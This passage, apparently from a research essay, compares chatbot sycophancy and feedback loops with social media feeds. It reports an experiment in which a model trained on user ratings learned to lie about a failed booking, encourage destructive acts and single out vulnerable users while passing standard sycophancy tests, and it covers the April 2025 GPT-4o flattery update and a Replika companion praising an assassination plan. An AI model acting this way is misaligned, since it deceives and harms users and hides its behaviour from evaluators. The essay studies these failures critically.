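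1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the effect of a single one. Moderation would level off quickly at that rate, and so would movement away from the mainstream. The conspiracy experiments found no fading at all over two months. One possible reason is that people who have learned why a particular piece of evidence is wrong can't easily go back to relying on it, whereas a general opinion about housing policy meets new arguments every week.

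### How a chatbot can pander and still moderate

The audit by Bisbee and colleagues found chatbots adapting to their users' politics, and Burn-Murdoch found them drawing people away from the extremes. Both can be true of the same chatbot. It panders if its replies are more conservative when a conservative asks than when someone else does, but it still moderates, in Burn-Murdoch's sense, if those replies are milder than the views of the person asking.

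Put the centre of a ten-point scale at 5, and suppose that a chatbot with no leaning of its own follows its users part of the way:

reply = 5 + b × (user's position − 5)

Everyone gets the same answer if b is 0, and gets their own opinion back if b is 1. The next table applies the 80/20 rule to two users, one at 9 and one at 1.

| b | Replies to the two users | Their new positions | Gap between them |
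|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 8.2 and 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 and 3 | 8.6 and 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 9.0 and 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.25 | 10 and 0 | 9.2 and 0.8 | 8.4 |

A chatbot panders if b is above 0 and narrows the gap if b is below 1. A chatbot with b at 0.5 does both, and it moderates half as much as one that gives everyone the same answer. The gap grows only when b is above 1, which means the chatbot goes further than its users do. Chatbots that extend a user's claims, like those in the delusional conversations, would be in that group.

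The few available measurements of b fall between 0 and 1. In Timoneda's test, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. If those users stood at 9 and 1, b was 0.45, and the answers leaned towards each group's position but were milder. (GPT-5.5 also leaned liberal overall, so conservatives would have had to move further to match its answers.) In the real conversations that Bisbee and colleagues checked, the equivalent figure was 0.32, but it was based on wording, which is only a rough guide to a position.

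The table has the same weakness as the 80/20 rule. A user at 9 who gets a reply at 7 may reasonably think the chatbot is on their side. They might move slightly towards the centre while becoming more confident, or they might not move at all. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) makes a similar point about social media arguments in which people use chatbots to help write their replies. The chatbot tends to reinforce whoever it is answering. Since people mostly discuss politics with those who agree with them, the paper predicts that this reinforcement will outweigh any moderation between opponents.

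### Where the two findings still conflict

If ChatGPT and Grok fully endorsed the user's view in the 60 to 90% of audit conversations that ended in agreement, b was close to 1 and their replies were hardly milder than the users' views. That would be hard to reconcile with Burn-Murdoch's results, which also covered GPT and Grok. The two sets of results are compatible if most of that agreement consisted of partial concessions, but the audit doesn't show whether it did.

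The prompts may explain some of the difference. Bisbee's simulated users were trying to win an argument, sometimes aggressively, while half of Burn-Murdoch's had no assigned views and so gave the chatbot less to agree with. Small changes in phrasing might matter too. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues ran controlled experiments on how the framing of a user's message influences sycophancy, and they advise asking rather than telling. Someone who asks whether flu shots are safe could get a different reply from someone who says they aren't.

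The topics differ too. The audit covered immigration, elections and vaccines, on which a chatbot can concede a point about values or distrust without changing its factual claims. Survey questions about policy often have no correct answer, so a chatbot can avoid offence by answering near the middle.

Burn-Murdoch's method and the audit measure different parts of a conversation. For example, Grok might give a conservative user a centrist answer on taxes and then recommend only conservative news outlets. Burn-Murdoch's method would count that conversation as moderation, even though the audit would count the recommendations as pandering.

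## Whether commercial pressure will make chatbots behave like feeds

How far a chatbot follows its user depends partly on its training, which its developer can change at any time. Dan Williams expects AI companies to compete on accuracy. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to push these companies towards whatever keeps people talking, as they think it did with social media feeds. But chatbots were sycophantic before any of them carried ads, so advertising can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

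### How ratings can reward agreement

Preference training often uses a second model to predict how people would rate a reply. The developer has the chatbot write replies, scores them with this preference model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters slightly favour replies that agree with the user, those replies will score slightly higher.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of a reply predict whether people prefer it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies, which people had rated for Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage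 points.

They also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, using 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the endorsement below a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. Training Claude 2 with this preference model increased some forms of sycophancy but not all. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

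In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues revisited the question with three sets of ratings, this time checking whether the user deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Ratings | Who gave them | Gap overall (points) | Gap for mistaken claims about morals or relationships (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
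| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter. But the Chatbot Arena votes, which come from real users, strongly favoured agreement with people who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. A company that relied more on its own users' ratings might therefore get a more sycophantic chatbot than one that relied on a careful panel.

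Developers also use language models as raters, and these may reward agreement when their instructions emphasise kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a rater whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained with a rater that played those values down. They had picked the values most likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

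### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably made a chatbot more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

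The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not report a test of the ratings alone, so the size of their effect is unknown.

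OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

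When OpenAI tests a new version on a small group, it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. Engagement can therefore influence which version everyone gets, even if the company never uses it as a reward in training. This resembles how a feed selects posts, but it is far slower. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In the earlier feed example, extreme videos grew from 10% to about half of the total in twelve rounds. At five updates a year, twelve rounds would take more than two years.

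The update also changed the chatbot for everyone at once, which made the problem easier to notice than it would be in a chatbot that flattered only a few people.

### Training a model on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a model learns mainly from user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that at first behaved well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model towards the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

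| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to do something destructive, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking system fails without the user seeing | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| User wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
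| User's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds. In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging them to do something destructive, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice. The descriptions of the vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues found that the model could also identify them from other clues.

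Training a chatbot on everyone's ratings together can therefore still lead it to treat people differently. Even if every reply to the 2% became harmful, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between this model and the original.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training helped more. With this filtering, the model in the booking task stopped lying about the booking but more often talked the user out of the trip.

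The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had set up to reward harm. It shows what such training can produce, but not that any company trains its chatbot this way. Similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters, over three times the size of the first, make it less likely that the small model was a special case. OpenAI says it combines many rewards, including accuracy and safety, which should make these outcomes less likely, but the GPT-4o update shows that the balance between rewards can fail.

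### The slower loop through everyone's writing

The slow loop through all users can also run without ratings, because developers train new models partly on public text. That text includes chatbot output and writing by people who repeat what chatbots have told them.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out how much a bias can grow when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a collection of photographs shows women who could be nurses or doctors, and people have labelled 67% of them as nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new woman a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next collection, the share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that labels 67% of the new women as nurses, matching its training data, leaves the share unchanged.

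In their formula, δ is the most by which a model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. In each round, people add m new items and models add k. The total growth in bias, however many rounds there are, is at most

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Let B be the extra bias that has built up in the training data. A model trained on that data has a bias of at most B + δ. New items from people add no extra bias, so the average across all new items is at most k(B + δ) ÷ (m + k). The build-up stops when this average equals B, which happens when B = δk ÷ m. Adding the model's own error, δ, gives the formula.

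With δ at 2 percentage points, the limits are as follows.

| New items from people | New items from models | Most the bias can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 4 points |
| 10% | 90% | 20 points |

A steady supply of human writing therefore limits the loop. But the formula assumes that models haven't influenced what people write, and a feedback loop with users would break that assumption. If half of the human items in the first row only repeated what a chatbot had said, they would count as the model's. The split would become 40 to 60, and the limit would double to 5 points.

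Taori and Hashimoto also found that models that sample words partly at random are more stable than models that search for the most likely text. Chatbots generally sample this way. But developers use preference training to move them away from the mix of views in their training data, which could make δ larger.

This formula leaves out changes in people's beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues study. Besides the mathematical model described earlier, they ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good. In each round, another copy of GPT-4.1-Nano, presented as an expert, summarised the group's beliefs for everyone in it. On all four topics they tried, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. The simulation showed both narrowing and escalation, but the participants were language models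 instructed to consult the expert and, in some cases, to trust it highly.

Their evidence from real users covers 837,989 conversations on a free site that gave access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three switches to a newer version for which there was enough data.

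The arrival of different users could have caused those changes, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six of their measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Even a clear fall in variety would support only half of the loop, because it would suggest that the new model had changed what people wrote, but not that the model had learned its views from earlier users.

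In their mathematical model, a loop between one person and a chatbot is also harder to start than a loop through everyone. With 100 users, a loop could start even if the users and the chatbot gave each other's beliefs little weight. With one user, the two weights must multiply to more than 1, so either Ruth must trust the chatbot more than her own evidence, or the chatbot must give her beliefs more weight than its own. Someone in a long delusional conversation might meet this condition, but most people asking about a flu shot probably wouldn't.

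### The argument from advertising

Brady and Finkel argue that Facebook polarised people without intending to. In 2009, it began to order posts by popularity, because its ad income depended on people's attention. Divisive posts held attention, so the algorithm spread them, and users who got likes for outrage learned to post more of it. Brady and Finkel expect the same to happen with chatbots, through many small design decisions that each keep people talking a little longer. They think the effect could be stronger than with feeds because a chatbot talks to people directly, adapts to their reactions and has more of their trust.

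Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October over 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it was expanding to 89 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

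The other large companies are also moving toward advertising. When Brady and Finkel wrote in June 2026, Google had told advertisers that it planned to bring ads to Gemini that year. Meta was already using people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants over several messages. The ads are labeled and separate from the answer, and the test's rules don't allow them near conversations about health or politics.

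So OpenAI would earn no ad revenue from Ruth's conversation about the flu shot. This weakens the incentive to agree with her, but doesn't remove it. If she likes how the chatbot talks to her about vaccines, she may come back for recipes and holiday plans, where ads can appear.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is in how the company designs the chatbot, not in advertisers changing particular answers. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address another commitment in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Keeping this commitment would rule out the most direct version of what they fear. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps it, and a company that selects for user satisfaction could still end up with a chatbot that people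 use for longer.

Brady and Finkel also assume that people come back because the chatbot agrees with them. The experiments described earlier support this for personal problems, where more people chose to continue with the agreeable chatbot, but not for practical decisions.

### Reasons for companies to prefer accuracy

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, and ad revenue of $2 billion a year would be about 6% of that, though a recent pace isn't strictly comparable to a full year's total. Even the $3 billion rate comes to $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with $96 a year from a Go subscriber.

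A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing power used in an extra hour of conversation and earns nothing from it, while a company that shows ads can earn more. But subscribers have to want to renew, and flattery could encourage them to. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o more than nine months before it showed any ads, so a company can end up rewarding a chatbot for agreeing with users even without advertising.

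Business customers have a stronger reason to want accuracy. A company that uses a chatbot to check contracts or write software loses money if the chatbot approves mistakes. Their demand for accuracy probably improves the underlying models for everyone, but developers can separately adjust how agreeable the consumer version is. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a single instruction removed most of GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy. How much a chatbot agrees with users is therefore partly a product decision, which commercial pressure could influence in either direction.

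Legal and reputational risk also matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, lists protection from legal and reputational harm among its goals. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train Claude, puts ethics ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict.

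Such documents give outsiders something to hold a company to, but they don't guarantee the result. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The changes to testing that followed may matter more. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a release over a model's behaviour even when users seemed to like the model. That policy would have stopped the April update if the company had acted on its testers' doubts. The promise would be harder to keep if the more agreeable version also brought in noticeably more money.

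### How to tell whether engagement is steering the answers

The most direct evidence on whether engagement shapes a chatbot's answers would be the company's own records of what it rewarded in training and how it chose between versions. Sycophancy alone would not be enough, since it can also come from ratings, automated judges or earlier stages of training. If a company repeatedly released the more agreeable of two equally accurate versions because people used it more, that would show engagement shaping the answers, even if nobody had intended the chatbot to flatter. If it repeatedly accepted lower use for more honest answers, that would be good evidence against Brady and Finkel.

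A company could also train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's rewards include return visits or conversation length, and then compare how often each corrects users who are wrong. Williams's results suggest that the comparison should include vulnerable users and their past conversations, because averages and standard tests could miss a change that affects only those users.

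Researchers outside the companies have to rely on weaker comparisons. They could use automated test accounts to repeat the same conversations every month on chatbots with and without ads, and see whether those with ads became more agreeable as advertising grew. Comparing ChatGPT's free and ad-free versions would be less informative. If OpenAI trained one model for both, the pressure from ads would affect paying users too, and the comparison would not reveal it. If the versions used different models, a difference between them might have a cause other than ads.

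Conlon and Schwardmann compared models by release date and found no significant trend in sycophancy, but their comparison dates from July 2026, when ChatGPT had carried ads for only five months.

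## Where the comparison with social media holds and where it fails

Even if advertising gave AI companies the same incentives social media companies have, the results could differ, because chatbots and feeds work differently. Some of the differences make a chatbot's feedback loop stronger than a feed's, and others make it weaker.

| Feature | Feed | Chatbot | Effect on the chatbot's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
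| Content | Someone must have made the item | Writes new text on request | Stronger for personal or unusual beliefs, weaker for well-known falsehoods |
| Signal | Clicks and watch time | The user's opinion in words | Stronger, but easier for the user to control |
| Stored state | Followed accounts and watch history | Conversation, memory and the model itself | Different: easy to reset in part, hard to reset fully |
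| Other people | An audience that can reward outrage | Nobody else present | Weaker pull towards outrage, but fewer objections |
| Trust | Many posters of varying credibility | Something like a personal adviser | Probably stronger, whether the advice is right or wrong |
| Direction | A different selection for each person | One model for millions of people | Different: views can converge while individuals grow surer |

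### Content and signals

A feed can escalate only as far as its supply of posts allows. In the earlier example, extreme videos could fill half of Ruth's feed after twelve rounds only if enough of them existed. This limit hardly matters for a popular subject like vaccines, which has plenty of alarming videos, but it matters much more for a belief that only one person holds.

A chatbot can respond to a user's story about her own family, while a social media feed has no videos about that family to recommend. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) gives the example of telling Claude that her mother is hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law or hiring a lawyer.

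Search engines also tend to return results that match the user's wording. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people often searched for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and didn't notice that this skewed the results. But a search engine can only return pages that somebody has already written.

A chatbot can be more restrictive than a feed about well-known false claims. A platform may host thousands of videos claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, while ChatGPT's answers to nearly every simulated partisan contradicted that claim. A chatbot's ability to write anything is therefore most worrying for beliefs that developers haven't anticipated and the model can't check.

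The chatbot also gets a clearer signal than a feed does. A feed can count an angry reply as interest, or lose track of a subject, as TikTok did when accounts that began with vaccine videos also watched cooking. Ruth tells the chatbot what she suspects and often why. This detail lets a sycophantic chatbot agree with her more precisely, but an accurate one can use it to address her actual reasons. Addressing people's reasons seems to be why chatbots could weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

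A chatbot user also has more control over what she reveals. She can ask whether flu shots are safe without stating her opinion, whereas it is hard to watch a video without giving the platform some information.

### What each system stores

Clearing a watch history removes much of what a video platform has learned about someone. Even with their histories intact, the automated accounts that switched from far-right to centrist viewing got ordinary sidebar recommendations after about 30 videos. The effect of following accounts lasts longer, and on X the accounts people followed kept influencing their feeds after the algorithm was turned off.

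Closing the window ends a conversation with a chatbot, but any memory remains, and deleting it may leave some of the information behind. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the internal instructions of Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in September 2026. Asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned it, and the instructions direct Muse not to point this out. Meta told TIME that people stay in control and can always ask Muse to forget specific things.

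Users can't reset a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a developer has trained a model to be too agreeable, it will still be too agreeable in a new conversation.

A reset also leaves the user's own belief in place. If Ruth has become 90% sure that flu shots are dangerous, she can delete everything the chatbot remembers about her and then restore the most important part, that belief, in her first message. On a new video account, she would have to search for the subject or wait for it to come up. Clearing a chatbot's memory may therefore do little to stop the loop unless she also changes how she words her questions.

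### Audiences and objections

On social media, people also influence one another directly. They can get likes and followers by expressing outrage, and they see what gets other people likes. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a small social network to test whether such influence could cause problems without an elaborate ranking algorithm.

The language model GPT-4o-mini simulated 500 users based on respondents to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about the news, reposted each other's posts and followed one another. Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

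The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that runs from −1 (all ties within a party) to +1 (all ties between parties). It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party. The top 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers (0.11² ≈ 0.012).

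Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic simulation doesn't quite show this, because popularity determined half of each timeline. A version that replaced the popular posts with recent ones is better evidence. The most-followed user's average follower count fell from 203 to 56, but users still mostly followed their own party, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the posts around them. However, the simulated users were language models, which may behave more like stereotypes of partisans than like real people.

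If the simulation is right, a private chat lacks one source of escalation. Ruth gets no likes or followers for sending a frightening message to a chatbot.

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, ran experiments on the influence of other people's judgements. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and earned money for correctly judging which colour was more common. Some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope for that colour but no reason to choose it.

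In the first experiment, 2,400 people worked in groups of eight. Some judged alone, while others saw how the previous group had answered. The table shows the results for people who earned extra for one colour.

| Condition | Chose the colour they hoped for | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| Saw the previous group's answers | 61.8% | 64.6% |

Without bias, people would have chosen the colour they hoped for 50% of the time. Seeing others' answers nearly doubled the excess over that baseline, from 6.2 to 11.8 percentage points. But it also made people more accurate, because the answers contained information about the dots.

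Hardy and colleagues explain both effects with Bayes' rule. Suppose a participant thinks each earlier answer has a 60% chance of being right. Each answer of "green" multiplies her odds of green by 1.5, and each answer of "blue" divides them by 1.5. If six of the eight people said green and two said blue, her odds of green increase by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. That increase is too large if the six people were also hoping for green.

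Every new participant in this experiment looked at the dots, whereas nobody takes another look at the evidence when a chatbot repeats Ruth's opinion back to her. She avoids the biases of a like-minded group but also loses the information that made groups more accurate, unless the chatbot supplies information of its own. An interviewee in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* calls the effect on delusional thinking "a sort of echo chamber for one".

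Objections from other people don't always help, since hostile replies on social media may make someone defend a view more strongly. But Ruth may feel she has discussed the matter enough with a chatbot and not consult a sceptical friend or doctor she trusts, which is probably a greater loss than missing hostile replies.

### A chatbot as adviser and companion

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan for weeks with Sarai, his chatbot companion on the app Replika. When he said he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed. It called his plan "very wise" and assured him he was well trained.

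Osler argues that Chail could use the chatbot like a notebook, to record and develop his plan, but also treated it as a companion whose approval made his beliefs seem like part of a shared reality. A notebook can't give approval, and a friend would probably have been alarmed by the plan.

Cults and conspiracy communities can also support a false belief, but people have to find them first. A chatbot is available immediately and adapts to what the user already thinks. A social media feed is more likely to lead someone to a community with an established story, whereas a chatbot can help the user develop a story that nobody else believes. This could leave the user more isolated, though it could also keep the belief from spreading.

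Osler speculates that approval from the chatbot, Sarai, may have helped turn Chail's belief into action, since psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Doctors judged that Chail was suffering from psychosis, and we can't tell from a single case what he would have done without the chatbot.

Osler's later paper with Kasper Møller Nielsen, *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026), is more cautious about treating such cases as a new disorder. They argue that many are familiar kinds of delusion with a new subject, and say that the field has anecdotes and case reports but no systematic empirical research. They propose that heavy users might instead undergo "existential drift", which need not involve delusion. These users feel connected to a shared world through the chatbot while their own world becomes more private.

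*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes that three features of chatbots may reinforce one another: they mirror the user's language, personalise their replies and validate beliefs without testing them against reality. This is a framework for future research, so it doesn't establish how much each feature contributes.

Trust matters for less extreme beliefs too. Ruth can see that a video tells one nurse's story, while a chatbot's reply may read like a summary of what is known. In the earlier example, she became 99% sure after seeing twelve more alarming messages than reassuring ones, because she took each message as a fair sample. Her belief would have changed less if she had thought the messages were selected. In the simulations, few users who knew about sycophancy became certain of a false belief.

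Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people trust AI more than other people. Participants deferred more to an AI than to other people in Glickman and Sharot's face-judging task, but not in Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts. Trust makes a chatbot more influential both when it corrects users and when it misleads them.

### Surer in private, more alike in public

Osler expects developers to reduce some of these problems through fact-checking and less sycophantic models, but she points out that a chatbot can't check most of what people say about their own lives. It can compare a claim about vaccines with published research, but if a user says her doctor dismissed her concerns, it has only her account.

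The same chatbot could give millions of people similar answers about vaccines while confirming each person's version of a private quarrel. People would then agree more on public questions while becoming more certain of their beliefs about their own lives. The findings on Claude fit this pattern, since conversations about relationships carried a higher risk of distortion than those about health or software.

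Both can also happen on a single political question. Take the earlier rule in which a person's new position is 80% their old one and 20% the chatbot's reply. Suppose that each reply is halfway between the user's position, x, and the chatbot's own position, c. After one conversation, the user's position is

0.8x + 0.2(0.5x + 0.5c) = 0.9x + 0.1c

The table shows two people's positions on a ten-point scale as they talk to a chatbot whose own position is 4. Each conversation reduces the distance between a person's position and the chatbot's by a tenth.

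| Conversations | Person who starts at 9 | Person who starts at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

If people average opinions in this way, the chatbot brings both users' opinions closer together even though it panders to each of them, and it moves the average of their opinions towards its own position. Each user could still become more confident, which a study that measured only their positions would miss.

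Feeds can also move everyone in the same direction, as X's algorithm did when it shifted people's views to the right. But that direction depends partly on what people post and how others respond, while a chatbot's developer can change the tone or emphasis of every conversation with one update. Such an update could quickly spread a correction, or a mistake like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

### Whether remedies for feeds carry over

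A chronological feed shows posts in order of time, without predicting what the user will like. A chatbot has no existing posts to show, so the nearest equivalent is a new conversation with memory off. This removes most personal information, but the reply still depends on the model's training and the wording of the question.

The random sequences in Batista and Griffiths' number-guessing experiment come closer, because they did not depend on the person's guess, and they helped people find the rule much more often. The equivalent for vaccines would be showing Ruth studies drawn at random from a suitable collection. Somebody would have to decide which studies belonged in it, whereas the researchers knew the rule and could choose sequences that fitted it.

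The same experiment suggests that removing flattery would not be enough. Another chatbot was told to praise people enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary one. The choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than praise.

Re-ranking a feed keeps the posts but changes their order. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested this on 13,835 simulated users of X. Moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with news more than adding extra news or attaching celebrity cues. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, moving up posts that showed empathy and reasoning was the only one of six remedies that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It also reduced the share of ties within a party from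 about 92% to 87%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

A developer can do something similar by having a chatbot write several replies and selecting the most balanced one. The user would see only that reply and wouldn't know what the others said. The remedy would also depend on how the developer scores replies, and such scores can end up favouring agreement, as they have in preference training.

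Hardy and colleagues tested a more precise method, which changes how often people see each answer. They estimated each participant's bias and gave every answer a weight:

weight = chance of this answer in the wider population ÷ chance of this answer from this person

Suppose people hoping for green say "green" 70% of the time when the dots are evenly split, while the wider population says it 50% of the time. A "green" from one of these people gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71, and a "blue" gets 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67. If ten such people give seven greens and three blues, each color's weighted total is about 5. Every answer still comes from the participant's own network, and the method doesn't require anyone to know the truth.

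Two further experiments, with 2,464 and 960 people, tested this method. In the second, answers from more biased people were more likely to reach others, as can happen on social media.

| How answers spread | Judged alone | Saw others' answers | Saw reweighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without favouring biased people | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Favouring more biased people | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

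The percentages show how often people chose the colour they hoped for. Reweighting removed about 80% of the increase in the first case and 73% in the second, with no significant loss of accuracy. Hardy and colleagues warn that reweighting may work less well on complex subjects tied to people's identities.

A private conversation contains no answers from other people to reweight. A chatbot could instead show Ruth how it would answer someone who trusts vaccines, or tell her which facts it would have emphasised for them. This would help users notice selective emphasis, which they find hard to detect. It would help less if the model slanted its answers the same way for everyone, because the two answers would then agree.

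### Why outside audits are harder

Researchers can often audit a feed by counting, because the same video appears for many accounts. With a list of extremist channels, for example, they can see who gets more of them. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so researchers have to judge what each reply means. They also have to repeat each question many times, because the replies can differ. Even in their large audit, Bisbee and colleagues couldn't clearly distinguish full agreement from a partial concession.

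Researchers can also test remedies on feeds without the platform's help. Piccardi's and Stray's teams used browser extensions to reorder posts after they reached the user's computer. An extension can't reorder a chatbot's reply in the same way. It could have another model rewrite the reply or add a warning, but the researchers would be testing the second model as well.

Memory is also hard to study because companies don't give researchers access to their memory features. Testing a new account would miss whatever a chatbot does after months with the same person. Real conversations are private, and severe cases are rare. At the rate of 1 in 1,300 found for Claude, a researcher who collected 1,000 random conversations would have a 46% chance of finding no severe cases.

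Chatbots are in one way easier to audit than feeds, because a researcher can put the same question to a model under two identities and compare the replies directly, whereas a feed's selection also depends on what people happen to post that day. Larooij and Törnberg note that feeds have also become harder to audit because major platforms have restricted researchers' access to data.

### Products that combine the two loops

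Some assistants now choose topics for their users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes an early example, released as a preview that September. Pulse was in effect a recommender system that wrote its own items. Each night it used ChatGPT's memory of a person, their chat history and their feedback to choose and research topics. The next day it presented the results as cards, which the person could rate with a thumbs up or down.

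OpenAI limited Pulse to one set of cards a day and said it wasn't meant to keep people scrolling. Users could ask for particular subjects. One student said Pulse had shown him useful travel information he would never have looked for, so a product like this can widen what people see.

But the chatbot loop loses a limit when an assistant acts unprompted, because the user no longer has to bring up the subject. If Pulse had detected that Ruth often discussed the flu shot, it could have sent her an update on a day when she wasn't thinking about the shot.

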